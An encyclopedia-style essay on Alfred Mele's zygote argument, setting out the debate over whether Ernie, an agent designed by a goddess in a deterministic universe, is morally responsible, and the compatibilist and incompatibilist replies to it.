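# The Zygote Argument: Are Agents Designed from Scratch to Act as Intended Responsible for What They Do?

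## Responsibility, determinism and the idea of a designed agent

The zygote argument is an argument about free will that the philosopher Alfred Mele set out in 2006. It concerns a man whom a designer creates, starting from a single fertilised cell, so that he will do one particular thing as an adult. It belongs to a larger group of arguments about people who act on motives that someone else gave them. If it is sound, nobody could deserve blame or praise for anything in a world where the past determines the future, however ordinary their birth and upbringing.

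### Deserving blame

In this debate, an agent is morally responsible for an action if the agent can deserve blame or praise for it. In everyday speech, people use "responsibility" more loosely. When they say that rich countries have a responsibility to help poor ones, for example, they mean a duty, which is a separate subject.

Causing something is also different from being responsible for it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, a person flips a switch and causes an explosion that she had no reason to expect. Her ignorance may clear her of blame. Small children can cause harm too, but most people think they are not yet the kind of agent who deserves blame.

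Legal liability and moral responsibility overlap, but they are not the same. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* treats legal judgement as a formal version of the judging that people mostly do informally. But a court may make an employer pay for an employee's careless driving even if the employer could not have prevented it, and a man who humiliates a friend at dinner deserves blame even though he has broken no law.

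De Marco and Cyr explain in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (2024) that the arguments in this area concern direct responsibility, which does not derive from responsibility for something earlier. A drunk driver who kills a pedestrian may have had little control over the car by then, but people blame him because he chose to drink. His responsibility for the death derives from his responsibility for that choice. These arguments also usually assume that the agent knows what he is doing, so the dispute is over whether he has the right kind of control.

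### Determinism and the positions on it

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens later. *Causal Determinism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, states that, given how things are at one time, "the way things go thereafter is fixed as a matter of natural law". Suppose a cashier steals a banknote from the till. If determinism is true, the state of the universe a thousand years earlier, together with the laws of nature, already ensured that the cashier would steal it.

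Determinism does not mean that anybody forced the cashier to steal. He wanted the money, thought about it and took it, and his thinking was one of the causes of the theft. Compatibilists, who hold that moral responsibility can exist in a deterministic world, appeal to this difference between being caused to act and being forced to. Moritz Schlick, writing in 1930, called freedom the opposite of compulsion. On his view, a man is unfree when he is locked up or chained, or when someone with a gun makes him do what he otherwise would not. Nobody compelled the cashier in any such way, so a compatibilist can accept determinism and still blame him.

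Incompatibilists deny that responsibility is compatible with determinism. Their best-known reason is the consequence argument, which Peter van Inwagen stated in 1983. If determinism is true, the theft is a consequence of the laws of nature and of events in the remote past. Neither the laws nor what happened before he was born is up to the cashier, so their consequences, including the theft, are not up to him either.

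Incompatibilism is only a claim about what would follow from determinism, and its supporters disagree about whether determinism is true and whether people act freely. Libertarians (unrelated to the political movement) think that people do act freely, and so that determinism is false. Robert Kane's version emphasizes moments when someone is torn between two options and has reasons for both. Suppose the cashier wavered between paying his rent and staying honest, and the same past and the same laws of nature allowed either choice. Whichever he chose, he chose for his own reasons, and on Kane's view he also helped to form the character from which he will act later.

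Sceptics about responsibility think that nobody deserves blame or praise. Some are sceptics because they believe in determinism. Others, such as Derk Pereboom, argue that people would lack the necessary control even if determinism were false. Galen Strawson reaches a similar conclusion through a regress. Suppose a cashier steals money because it seems worthwhile to him. Strawson argues that to be ultimately responsible for the theft, the cashier would have to be responsible for the character that made it seem worthwhile. He would therefore have to have chosen that character, but he would have made that choice with an earlier character, which he would also have to have chosen, and so on. A sceptic can still fire the cashier or urge him to change. Pereboom keeps much of ordinary moral criticism because it protects victims and improves wrongdoers, without supposing that anyone deserves it.

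### What compatibilists require

Compatibilists do not think that every uncoerced act is a responsible one, so they need to explain what responsibility requires. An early proposal was that the agent would have acted differently if he had chosen to. Compulsion is a problem for this proposal, because a man with an overwhelming urge to wash his hands might well have refrained if he had chosen to, yet he does not seem able to refrain.

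In 1969 Harry Frankfurt turned attention away from alternatives. In his example, Black wants Jones to perform a certain action and is ready to interfere with Jones's deliberation if Jones shows any sign of doing something else. Jones performs the action on his own, and Black never interferes. Jones could not have done otherwise, but he still seems responsible. Critics have contested the example, chiefly by asking how Black could know in advance what Jones would do unless determinism already held. Many compatibilists nonetheless concluded from it that responsibility depends on what actually produces an action. Most of their current proposals fall into two families.

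One family of theories bases responsibility on responsiveness to reasons. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza (1998) require that the process behind an action respond to a sane and connected pattern of reasons, some of them moral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* illustrates this with Matilda, who is enjoying a waltz too much to stop for $100 but would stop for $1,000. Her conduct makes sense if she would also stop for larger sums, but not if she would stop for $1,000 and keep dancing for $1,001. Fischer and Ravizza allow that a responsible person may recognise a reason and fail to act on it. Matilda might hear that her mother has had a serious accident, admit that she ought to go, and keep waltzing. Most people who knowingly do wrong are in the same position, so a requirement strict enough to exclude her would excuse nearly every wrongdoer.

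The other family of theories bases responsibility on harmony between a person's actions and their deeper values. Frankfurt compared two drug addicts, both of whom want the drug and will take it. One is content to be moved by that craving, while the other hates it and wishes a different desire would move him. Frankfurt held that only the willing addict takes the drug freely, because he wants to have the desire that moves him. Gary Watson objected that wanting to want something is just one more desire, and that there is no special reason to treat it as the person's own view. He instead required harmony between what moves someone and what that person judges to be good. Philosophers often call the privileged values and desires in such theories the "deep self".

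### What history might add

An agent can have responsiveness and harmony at a given moment whatever her history, just as a stone can weigh a kilogram however it came to do so. A historical condition on responsibility adds a requirement on how the agent came to have the values she acts on. Responsibility then depends partly on the past, in the way that a burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it, however it looks.

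Mele argues for such a condition by comparing pairs of characters, such as Chuck and Sally. Chuck liked torturing animals when he was young, had some misgivings, and deliberately trained himself out of them. Today he stalks and kills a homeless man. Sally was one of the kindest people on earth when she went to bed last night. While she slept, a team of psychologists erased her values and implanted Chuck's, leaving her memory intact. She wakes surprised by a desire to kill a neighbour, finds on reflection that it fits her values perfectly, and kills him that afternoon. The two killers have much the same values and respond to reasons in much the same way, yet many people judge that Chuck is responsible and Sally is not.

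Frankfurt disagreed with that judgement. He wrote that if a person is wholeheartedly behind what he does, "it really does not matter how he got that way". Everyone, after all, gets their character from circumstances they did not control.

Those who side with Mele still have to say which histories matter, and Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, distinguishes two ways to do so. One is a negative condition, which rules out a certain kind of past. Under his own proposal, an agent is not responsible for an action if (1) for years her values ruled out even a desire to do this sort of thing; (2) she was responsible for having those values; (3) recent manipulation, to which she did not consent, suddenly and radically transformed them; and (4) she now either cannot bring herself to refrain or could refrain only by drawing on values that the manipulators gave her. Sally meets all four conditions,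 so under this proposal she is not responsible for her action.

A positive condition requires a past of the right kind. Fischer and Ravizza hold that an agent must have taken responsibility for the process that produces her actions. She does this by coming to see, on suitable evidence, that her choices affect the world and that other people may fairly resent or thank her for them. Mele is wary of requiring such a past because of an imaginary woman, Athena, who comes into existence fully formed, with beliefs, values and the power to shed any value she dislikes. If Athena is possible and can be responsible for the first thing she does, responsibility requires no past at all. Mele does not claim that she is possible. In *Initial Design, Manipulation, and Moral Responsibility* (2021), Fischer agrees with Mele that history matters and prefers the positive condition.

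### Manipulation arguments

Stories like Sally's can serve as counterexamples to a particular compatibilist theory. They can also serve as the starting point for an attack on compatibilism itself. Cyr (2019), in *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility*, uses a gentler story, adapted from Mele. A professor wants a gifted student, Beth, to drop her hobbies and friends and do nothing but study. Persuasion fails, so the professor has neuroscientists secretly brainwash her. Beth is surprised to find that she would rather study than go on the camping trip she had planned. She weighs the reasons, stays at home and offends her friends. The argument then runs as follows, with any manipulated agent in Beth's place:

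1. The manipulated agent is not morally responsible for what she does.
2. No difference that matters to responsibility separates the manipulated agent from an ordinary agent in a deterministic world.
3. Therefore ordinary agents in a deterministic world are not morally responsible for what they do, and compatibilism is false.

The thought behind step 2 is that Beth's choice came from the neuroscientists' work, which was outside her control, just as everybody's choices in a deterministic world come from the distant past and the laws of nature, which are outside their control. The best-known relative of Mele's zygote argument is Pereboom's four-case argument. It starts with a man whom neuroscientists directly manipulate into murder and moves through two intermediate cases to an ordinary murderer in a deterministic world. Pereboom claims that nothing relevant to responsibility changes from one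 case to the next.

A compatibilist has to reject one of the premises. In the hard-line reply, the compatibilist rejects step 1 and accepts that the manipulated agent is responsible. In the soft-line reply, the compatibilist accepts step 1 but rejects step 2, arguing that manipulated agents lack something that ordinary determined agents can have. Michael McKenna made these labels standard in 2008 and credits them to Kane.

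The hard line looks harsh, but its defenders can point out that religious conversion or parenthood sometimes transforms people's values in ways they neither foresaw nor chose, and others still hold them responsible. The soft line fits first reactions better but is harder to defend, because an opponent can try to write a new story in which the manipulated agent meets whatever condition the soft-liner says is missing. De Marco and Cyr also stress that both labels apply case by case, so a philosopher can take a soft line on one story and a hard line on another.

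### Creating an agent and altering one

In *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*, De Marco (2022) sets out the usual explanation of what is wrong with brainwashing, which is that it bypasses a person's control over her own mental life. Adults can examine their values and then endorse, keep or revise them. Sally's psychologists gave her new values without engaging any of those capacities.

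Bypassing cannot be the whole explanation, because much ordinary influence also bypasses people's judgement. Mele imagines Carl, who has sworn off snacks for six months. Someone flashes subliminal messages that give him a daily urge to eat one. Carl can always resist, and gives in about one time in twenty. He seems no less responsible for eating those snacks than someone whose urges arise in the usual way. Mele's condition therefore requires much more than bypassing, including a radical change in values that the agent had held for years.

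In Mele's zygote case, the designer makes the agent from scratch, and her work is over before he is born. He has no earlier character or values for her to override. She cannot bypass his capacities for examining his values, because they do not exist yet, and when they develop they work as anyone else's do. De Marco and Cyr conclude that an appeal to bypassing cannot distinguish such a man from an ordinary agent in a deterministic world. Mele's negative condition does not exclude him either, since no one has replaced values he had held for years. A positive condition may also fail to exclude him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that an incompatibilist can write the required history into the designer's plan, so that the agent grows up and takes responsibility for himself in the normal way.

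Cyr doubts that creating an agent counts as manipulating one, so "design case" is the safer name for stories of this kind. The difference between creating and altering an agent affects what some philosophers say about blame. Pereboom reports in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* that Fischer denies responsibility when manipulators intervene directly at the time of the act, but accepts it when they intervene only at the start of the agent's life. Cyr describes a related position on which tinkering in mid-life reduces a person's responsibility without removing it, while design at the outset does not reduce it, because it involves no tinkering. Yet many people who hear of a man created to do a certain deed judge that he is not responsible for it. They cannot be objecting to what the designer did to his earlier self, since he had none, so their objection must rest on either the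 determinism of his world or the designer's role in creating him.

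## Mele's case and the argument built on it

Mele tells the story in his book *Free Will and Luck* (2006). Diana is a goddess in a deterministic universe, and she wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the laws of nature and the complete current state of the universe. From these she works out that a zygote with a particular make-up, placed in a woman called Mary, will grow into a man who will bring about the event. He will think rationally about what to do, judge that a certain action is best, and perform it because of that judgement, which will cause the event. So she puts atoms together to create the zygote in Mary. It grows into Ernie, who thirty years later acts as she predicted.

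Mele calls the action A and the event E and does not say what they are. To give Ernie something to be blamed for, suppose he owns a failing furniture business, A is setting fire to a competitor's warehouse, and E is the fire. Ernie considers the money and the risk of prison, decides the fire is worth the risk, and strikes the match. Nobody has threatened him, and he has never heard of Diana.

### What the details are for

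A compatibilist who thinks Ernie does not deserve blame will look for something wrong with him, or with what Diana did to him, that ordinary people in a deterministic world need not share. Mele chose the details of the case to exclude any such defect.

Mele makes the universe deterministic partly so that Diana can be sure Ernie will start the fire. If it were undetermined until the last second whether Ernie would strike the match, a libertarian could say that Ernie settled the matter himself. Mele also needs determinism because compatibilists hold that people can be responsible for what they do in a deterministic universe, and a case set in an indeterministic one would be poor evidence against that view.

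Diana deduces what Ernie will do. If she had only guessed, his setting the fire might have been luck on her part, and it would be doubtful that she had designed him to do it. Some philosophers doubt that even a goddess could make this deduction. Deery and Nahmias, in *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, argue that determinism does not make perfect prediction possible in any world with laws like ours. De Marco and Cyr suggest considering an agent who performs the act but had a small chance of passing out just beforehand, so that nobody could have predicted the act with certainty. If he still seems not to be responsible, the argument may not need perfect prediction.

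Mele concedes that the case depends on a view about the laws of nature. On the Humean view, these laws are only the best summary of everything that ever happens, including what Ernie does at thirty. Diana could not know such laws when she made the zygote, because some of the events they summarise had not happened yet. The story therefore works only if the laws are already in place when she acts.

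Diana acts only once, at the very beginning, so critics can't object that someone tampered with Ernie's values or controlled his mind. In one version of Pereboom's first case, neuroscientists produce a man's every mental state from moment to moment, and some critics reply that he is hardly an agent. That objection doesn't apply to Ernie. Mele, like Cyr, doubts that what Diana does is manipulation, and he calls the argument one from original design. Kearns (2011), in *Aborting the zygote argument*, sees nothing odd in manipulating a person before he exists, but adds that nothing of substance depends on whether we call it manipulation.

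Schlosser, in *Manipulation and the zygote argument*, objects that Diana has to arrange much more than the single act suggests. The zygote's properties are few compared with the circumstances Ernie will meet in thirty years, including his parents, his schools and the competitor. In other surroundings, the same cell might have become a man who never burned anything. Diana must therefore fit the cell to all the circumstances that will shape him, and Schlosser counts this as indirect manipulation, which ordinary people in a deterministic world do not undergo. But in any deterministic universe, an ordinary zygote also fits its surroundings in a way that produces the life that follows, although nobody chose that fit on purpose. Schlosser's objection therefore succeeds only if a designer's purposes can affect what Ernie deserves.

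The other stipulations concern Ernie himself. He is mentally healthy, deliberates reliably, has the information he needs and is "ideally self-controlled", so a compatibilist cannot excuse him as she might excuse an addict, someone who is deluded or someone who did not know that matches start fires. No one forced any of his relevant attitudes on him, and none of them compel him, which rules out brainwashing, phobias and threats. Ernie acquired his attitudes by growing up. If Diana forced them on him just because earlier causes fixed the result, then everyone in a deterministic world has coerced attitudes.

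Mele also considers unsheddable values. A value is unsheddable for someone over a period if he can neither get rid of it nor weaken it much in that time, as a mother may be unable to stop caring about her child. If Diana had given Ernie a permanent hatred of his competitor and he had acted on it, a compatibilist could say that he had no power to revise his motive. Mele allows that Ernie may have some unsheddable values, but stipulates that none helps to motivate A.

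Ernie therefore meets a set of conditions that Mele had proposed, on the compatibilist's behalf, as sufficient for acting freely. Some compatibilists have other conditions, so Kearns stipulates that Ernie meets those too, and any suggested later, as long as they are consistent with the story and with one another. A compatibilist who wants to excuse Ernie must then find a condition that the story rules out.

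Diana planned the fire, but she may not have cared how Ernie would treat his employees or whether he would lie to his landlord. Someone might then hold that he is responsible for the lie but not for the fire. Mele therefore extends the story so that Diana makes the zygote intending Ernie to do everything he ever does.

### The premises and the conclusion

Mele's original argument has two premises:

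1. Because of how his zygote was made in his deterministic universe, Ernie does not act freely and is not morally responsible for anything.
2. As far as free action and responsibility are concerned, the origin of Ernie's zygote does not differ significantly from the origin of any normal human zygote in a deterministic universe.
3. So determinism precludes free action and moral responsibility.

Premise 1 rests mainly on people's intuitions about the case, but Mele argues for premise 2, the no-difference premise. He imagines a second deterministic universe, very like the first, in which a zygote with exactly the same make-up forms in Mary at the same moment by ordinary conception, without Diana's involvement. This second Ernie lives the same life in every detail, and at thirty he sets fire to the same warehouse after the same deliberation. Neither Ernie had any say in what produced his zygote,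 the rest of the universe at that time, or the laws of nature, so it is hard to see how one could deserve blame if the other does not.

This resembles van Inwagen's consequence argument, but Mele does not infer that Ernie's actions are not up to him. He uses the lack of say only to argue that the two Ernies do not differ in responsibility, and he points out that they could both be responsible. A compatibilist can therefore accept premise 2 and reject premise 1. Fischer does so in *The Zygote Argument remixed*, where he reverses the order of the argument by reasoning from a child of ordinary parents to Diana's Ernie.

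As Fischer notes, Mele is agnostic about premise 1 and therefore about the argument's conclusion. He is much surer of premise 2, and advises compatibilists to attack premise 1 because he sees "no way around premise 2" (quoted in Schlosser). Mele also says that the argument is a significant part of what keeps him from becoming a compatibilist. This is consistent with his agnosticism. If he is confident that the two Ernies are either both responsible or both not, and cannot tell whether Diana's Ernie is responsible, he cannot tell whether anyone in a deterministic world is.

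### What "precludes" adds

In *The Zygote Argument is invalid*, Mickelson (2015) accepts both premises for the sake of argument but denies that the conclusion follows. She argues that the premises show at most that nobody in a deterministic world acts freely or responsibly. Saying that determinism *precludes* responsibility means that determinism is the reason nobody is responsible, and neither premise contains that claim.

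The same gap appears in an argument about eyesight. Tom is sitting in a windowless room and cannot see radio waves. When it comes to seeing radio waves, he is no different from anyone else in a windowless room. It follows that nobody in a windowless room can see radio waves, but not that windowless rooms prevent people from seeing them. Tom would not see any in an open field either, because human eyes do not respond to radio waves.

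Mickelson suggests that Ernie may lack responsibility for the reason given in Galen Strawson's regress argument, which holds that a responsible person would have to have created his own character from nothing. Neither Ernie nor anyone else has done that, whatever the laws of nature are like. If that is why Ernie is not responsible, determinism does not explain his lack of responsibility. Mickelson allows that determinism may still help people see the problem, because in a deterministic universe they can trace the fire neatly back to a cell over which Ernie had no control. But this does not show that the laws produced his lack of control.

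The difference matters most to libertarians, who hope that people can be responsible if their choices are not determined. If determinism is why Ernie is not responsible, he might be responsible without it. But if the reason is that he did not create himself, removing determinism would not help, and libertarians would face the same problem as compatibilists.

It might seem that the word "because" in premise 1 already supplies the missing explanation. Mickelson replies that Mele expressly denies having a premise that singles out determinism as the threat. Kearns shows how hard it would be to add one, by asking what exactly is supposed to make Ernie unfree:

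- If the answer is determinism, only people who are already incompatibilists will accept premise 1.
- If it is determinism and design working together, ordinary people in a deterministic world lack half of what makes Ernie unfree, and premise 2 is false.
- If it is design alone, Ernie should still seem unfree in a world without determinism.

Kearns tests the last answer with a new story, in which the way Diana built Ernie gives him a small chance, every few seconds, of becoming incapacitated. By luck he never does, and he carries out her whole plan. Ernie may still seem unfree, but Mele supported premise 2 by comparing two deterministic universes, and that comparison doesn't help when one of them is not deterministic. Kearns has a good case against any version of the argument that specifies the cause in advance. A version that leaves the cause open avoids this difficulty. In 2013 Patrick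 Todd recommended that defenders of the argument drop the "because" for a similar reason, namely that incompatibilists may want to explain Ernie's lack of responsibility in different ways.

Mickelson thinks that anyone who wants to keep the word "precludes" must add a premise that determinism is what makes Ernie unfree, and must then show that this explains his case better than rival explanations such as Strawson's. One could instead support the new premise with the consequence argument, but then the conclusion would rest on that argument and the story would not need Diana.

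In 2016, De Marco proposed a shortcut, which was to add the premise that ordinary people could act freely in some possible world. If they could, Strawson's explanation is wrong, and determinism looks like the only explanation left. Mickelson (2020), in *The Zygote Argument Is Still Invalid*, replies that this is still an inference to the likeliest explanation, and that the added premise assumes that sceptics like Strawson are mistaken without arguing against them. In the eyesight case, if people outside windowless rooms could see radio waves, the walls would be an obvious possible explanation, but someone would still have to rule out the others. De Marco also thinks that the choice between the two conclusions matters little to the debate. That is fair if the only question is whether compatibilism is true, since either conclusion counts against it.

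### The revised conclusion

Mickelson put her objection to Mele at a workshop in Budapest in 2012. She says the simplest repair is to weaken the conclusion, and Mele did so in the version he published in 2013. By then he had also dropped "because" from premise 1, and he was arguing only about responsibility. His new conclusion is that, in any possible deterministic world, a human being who develops from a normal human zygote is not morally responsible for anything. In 2019 he restated the argument in a form whose validity nobody disputes. One premise is that if Ernie is not responsible for anything he does, then no human being who grows from a normal zygote in a deterministic world is responsible for anything either. The other premise is that Ernie is not responsible for anything he does, and the conclusion is that these human beings are not responsible for anything either.

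Mickelson reserves the word "incompatibilism" for the claim that determinism is what takes responsibility away. Mele uses it for the weaker claim that determinism and responsibility never occur together, and philosophers have not agreed on which usage is right. This disagreement does not affect her objection, because the word does not appear in the argument.

If the revised argument's premises are true, then in a deterministic world the cashier who robs the till does not deserve blame for it, and no one else with an ordinary birth deserves blame for what they do. That would defeat compatibilists who want to defend everyday blame. But the argument cannot show that the cashier would deserve blame if determinism were false, so libertarians and sceptics can both accept it and still disagree about that.

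The restriction to normal human zygotes also leaves a little room for compatibilism. Athena, the woman who comes into existence fully formed, was never a zygote. If she could exist in a deterministic world and be responsible for her first act there, responsibility would be compatible with determinism. This would be little help to compatibilists concerned with ordinary human beings, who develop from zygotes.

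The argument must also exempt Diana. Mickelson observes that, on a natural reading, she works a miracle when she assembles the zygote. If so, the past and the laws did not fix everything that happened, and her universe is not deterministic. The difficulty is minor, because the argument can be limited to people who are subject to the laws of nature, as Ernie is from conception onwards.

### Todd's weaker premise

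Premise 1 asks people to judge that Ernie deserves no blame at all. In 2011 Todd argued that this is more than incompatibilists need. Suppose a passer-by sees Ernie set the fire and puts his blameworthiness at eight out of ten. She then learns about Diana. On the original argument she has to come down to zero, whereas Todd would be satisfied with seven. He built his version on a case of Pereboom's in which neuroscientists program a man at the start of his life, and De Marco and Cyr restate it for Ernie:

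1. If Ernie is less blameworthy because of his origin, determinism by itself makes people less blameworthy.
2. If determinism by itself makes people less blameworthy, compatibilism is false.
3. Ernie is less blameworthy because of his origin.
4. So compatibilism is false.

Step 1 applies the no-difference premise to degrees of blame. Step 3 is easier to accept than the original premise 1, since anyone who thinks that Ernie deserves no blame also thinks that he deserves less, and some people who would still blame him will agree that he deserves less because of Diana's part in his life. A compatibilist who takes the hard line on Todd's version therefore has to say both that Ernie is blameworthy and that the passer-by should stay at eight. That is harder to defend, because it means that learning about Diana should not make anyone blame Ernie even slightly less.

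But Todd's argument needs a step that the original did not. Compatibilism is false by definition if nobody in a deterministic world deserves any blame, but it is true if people there deserve, say, seven-tenths of the blame they seem to deserve. Todd therefore needs step 2 to get from less blame to none. He defends it by challenging compatibilists to name something about determinism that could reduce blame without removing it. They might say that a person's character comes partly from factors beyond his control. Todd answers that in a deterministic world it comes entirely from such factors, and that if partial dependence reduces blame, total dependence should remove it. They might say instead that determinism takes away the ability to do otherwise. Todd finds it odd to hold that people are more responsible with that ability but still mostly responsible without it.

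The challenge is fair, but it does not establish step 2. Many people think that a brutal childhood reduces a criminal's blame without removing it, although the child had no control over how his parents treated him. So, at least in ordinary judgement, an influence that someone could not control at all can excuse him only partly. Todd could reply that a brutal childhood is only one influence among several, while determinism covers all of them. That reply works only if the excuses add up until no blame remains, and a compatibilist will deny that they do so in someone who can still think clearly and control himself.

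Several philosophers have tried to turn the weakening to the compatibilist's advantage. Tierney (2012), in *A maneuver around the modified manipulation argument*, argues that once Todd treats responsibility as a matter of degree, compatibilists are better equipped to answer the original argument. They can say, for instance, that people who feel uneasy about blaming Ernie notice that he deserves less blame and mistakenly conclude that he deserves none. Justin Capes also argues that compatibilists can admit that determinism reduces blame. Khoury constructs a parallel argument for compatibilism and claims that Todd's argument poses no special threat because the two are equally powerful.

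Todd makes things harder for compatibilists who want to leave everyday blame unchanged, since they must now defend all eight points of the passer-by's blame. Compatibilists who accept somewhat less blame in a deterministic world have an easier answer to Todd than to Mele, because they can accept Todd's judgement about Ernie and dispute step 2. But they must still explain why determinism should reduce blame at all, and Ernie's case offers little help. A common reason to partly excuse someone is that the right choice was unusually hard for them, and Mele stipulates that Ernie has ideal self-control.

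## Is Ernie responsible? The first premise

Every version of the zygote argument, including Todd's weaker one, depends on a judgement about Ernie. Many people who hear the story immediately feel that he does not deserve blame for the fire, or that he deserves less than he otherwise would. First impressions can be wrong, so a compatibilist may fairly ask what supports this one.

### The case for excusing Ernie

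Mele expects incompatibilists to compare Ernie to a robot. On this comparison, which he borrows from Tomis Kapitan, Diana causes Ernie to act much as engineers program a machine's responses to its surroundings. Unlike a simple robot, Ernie deliberates, but Diana planned his deliberation too. Ernie cares more about the money than about the risk of prison, and Diana chose that cell because it would grow into a man who did. If second thoughts at the warehouse gate would have stopped him, she would have foreseen them and made a different cell.

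Todd, in *Manipulation Arguments and the Freedom to do Otherwise*, takes Diana's lack of worry as a sign that Ernie is not free to do otherwise. If she had left him free to go home without striking the match, she ought to be a little nervous that he might. Todd thinks the intuition that Ernie lacks this freedom is arguably stronger than the direct intuition that he is not responsible. Her calm alone proves little, since a woman who leaves her purse with an honest friend isn't nervous either, and the friend could still take the money. Diana's confidence is different because nothing could have upset her plan. Compatibilists who follow Frankfurt can agree with Todd and still hold Ernie responsible, since they deny that responsibility requires the freedom to do otherwise.

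Russell's *Selective Hard Compatibilism* gives a fuller diagnosis by distinguishing having a capacity from controlling how one exercises it. Suppose Ernie would have gone home if he had seen a night watchman inside the warehouse. Then he can respond to reasons. But there were good reasons not to burn even an empty warehouse, and given the past and the laws of nature, he was always going to ignore them. Incompatibilists say he controls how he exercises his capacity only if he could have decided differently in exactly the same circumstances.

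Russell also argues that libertarians would not object if a designer implanted a capacity that did include this kind of control, because the designer could not use it to steer anyone. On this view, the problem with Ernie is that he cannot do otherwise, and he would have the same problem if nobody had made him.

This is the best case for premise 1 because it identifies something that Ernie lacks. But everybody in a deterministic world lacks it, and compatibilists already deny that responsibility requires it. Anyone who could show that responsibility does require it could refute compatibilism without the zygote argument.

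Mele saw that if incompatibilists excuse Ernie partly because they already believe that determinism rules out responsibility, their reaction is poor evidence for that belief. He suggested putting the case to "reflective agnostics", people who have thought about compatibilism and not made up their minds. Their reactions would be better evidence, but it would still be unclear which part of the story they were reacting to.

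### Kearns's four readings

Kearns bases his objection on that uncertainty. He distinguishes four readings of premise 1, which differ on why Ernie is not responsible, and argues that the zygote argument fails on all of them. If the reason is determinism, only incompatibilists will accept the premise.

Suppose instead that Ernie is not responsible because of determinism combined with design. This conflicts with premise 2, and Kearns adds that it also conflicts with the conclusion. If the conclusion is true, determinism removes responsibility on its own, so the combination cannot be the explanation. That inference is a little hasty. If a man dies from drinking wine laced with arsenic, he died because he drank the poisoned wine, even though arsenic in water would also have killed him. An incompatibilist can likewise say that Ernie is not responsible because a goddess determined what he would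 do, while believing that determinism is what removes his responsibility. But the incompatibilist then needs some way to tell whether determinism or design has this effect, since Ernie's case contains both.

The third possibility is that design excuses Ernie independently of determinism. Kearns describes an Ernie who might become incapacitated at any moment, but doubts that even this case isolates the effect of design. This Ernie's only alternative to carrying out the plan is to collapse, so he too may lack the ability to do otherwise. And if design does excuse him, the reason may be that he is another person's tool, which the cashier who robs the till is not.

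On the remaining reading, premise 1 gives no reason at all. People simply find it intuitive that Ernie is not responsible, and premise 2 extends the verdict to everyone else. Mele's later versions, which drop the word "because", are closest to this. Kearns replies that if Diana's success is not what moves people, Ernie should seem just as unfree in deterministic worlds where her plan is missing or goes differently. He offers four:

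- Diana miscalculates, and Ernie's life is nothing like the one she planned.
- She makes him without planning or predicting anything he will do.
- He discovers that she made him and carries out her plan because he is grateful.
- A slip in her work lets him discover the plan, and he rebels and lives a completely different life.

Kearns thinks that many people would say Ernie is free in these stories, and that only a committed incompatibilist would deny it.

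Kearns draws a general dilemma from this. If Diana's successful plan helps to explain why Ernie is not responsible, his case differs from the cashier's, and the verdict does not carry over. If her plan plays no part, it should be easy to describe determined people who seem equally unfree but have no successful designer, and Kearns finds none. He concludes that compatibilists can reject the argument without deciding whether Ernie is responsible. De Marco and Cyr describe a related dilemma from Kadri Vihvelin, who supposes that people excuse Ernie because they see him as Diana's tool. If that is a good reason to excuse him, it does not apply to ordinary people, and if it is a bad reason, the intuition is not evidence.

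### What a defender can answer

A defender of the argument can distinguish what prompts a judgement from what makes it true. A man may notice a mole on his back only because a friend points at it, but the pointing doesn't make the mole dangerous. Similarly, Diana's plan may draw attention to the normally overlooked causes that fix everyone's actions in a deterministic world. The rebellious Ernie would then seem free only because the story draws attention to his defiance. The earlier state of the universe fixed his rebellion just as firmly as it fixed the original Ernie's fire, and Diana's arithmetic error gave him no extra control.

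This could explain the pattern Kearns found, but his own explanation, that people react to one person's control over another, fits it equally well. To choose between them, the defender has to return to Mele's comparison of two Ernies, one made by Diana and one conceived in the ordinary way. If that comparison shows that having a designer makes no difference to responsibility, then Diana's role doesn't excuse Ernie, even if it makes people want to excuse him. Kearns has therefore not refuted the argument, but he has shown that premise 1 is of little use to an incompatibilist without a strong defence of premise 2.

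Premise 2 can also be used against the argument's defender. Kearns points out that someone who accepts it and judges the rebel free may conclude that the obedient Ernie is free as well. He suggests that the rebel case could be the start of a positive argument for compatibilism, though he admits that such an argument might have the same faults as the zygote argument. The intuition that the obedient Ernie is not responsible then conflicts with the intuition that the rebellious Ernie is, and there is no obvious reason to trust the first more than the second.

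### Accepting that Ernie is responsible

Compatibilists who take the hard line say that Ernie deserves blame for the fire. Frankfurt has to agree, since he thinks that a person's history is irrelevant if the person is wholeheartedly behind what he does. As Mele notes, Frankfurt adds that the person's desires must fit reasonably well with the rest of his psychology, since otherwise they are not really his own. This allows Frankfurt to excuse someone who acts on a stray craving unrelated to anything else he wants, but Ernie's desire to save his business is connected to his other desires. Frankfurt also holds that the origin of a person's motives does not even affect how freely he acts, so he would tell Todd's passer-by to keep her rating of Ernie at eight out of ten.

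Mele counts Watson as an ally of Frankfurt here, though Watson and Frankfurt disagree about which mental states matter. Ernie passes Watson's test too, because he judges that the fire is worth the risk and acts on that judgement. Whether he passes depends on what he is like at thirty, not on who put the cell in Mary.

Russell imagines a pair much like Mele's two Ernies, one designed and the other not. Neither can do anything that the other cannot, and neither they nor the people who deal with them could detect any difference. Russell argues that a compatibilist who excuses only one of them needs a principled reason, and cannot simply assume that origins matter and then write a rule that excludes designers.

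One can take the hard line without finding Ernie's guilt obvious. McKenna, replying to Pereboom's four cases, starts with the ordinary murderer in a deterministic world. An open-minded person has no decisive reason to deny that this man is responsible, so she should be undecided about him. If Pereboom is right that nothing relevant changes between the cases, she should also be undecided about the man whom neuroscientists manipulated. McKenna adds that people's intuitions developed alongside ordinary practices and are a poor guide to circumstances so remote from them. In *Moral Responsibility, Manipulation Arguments, and History* (2012), he defends views like Frankfurt's more broadly, arguing that compatibilists who think responsibility requires a certain history have not discredited them. Applied to this case, McKenna's strategy blocks the argument without establishing that Ernie deserves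 blame, because it leaves premise 1 no better supported than its denial.

To "bite the bullet" is to accept an unwelcome consequence of one's view. In *Manipulation, Moral Responsibility, and Bullet Biting* (2013), Mele uses stories of brainwashing and the story of Ernie to ask when compatibilists should do this. A compatibilist can excuse Sally, the kind woman who woke up with a killer's values, by adopting Mele's negative historical condition. That condition does not excuse Ernie, and if Mele is right that premise 2 is secure, no other condition will excuse him without also excusing everyone in a deterministic world. So a compatibilist has to say that Ernie deserves blame for a crime that a goddess arranged thirty years earlier. Frankfurt has to say that both Ernie and Sally deserve blame, and the verdict about Sally is arguably harder to believe.
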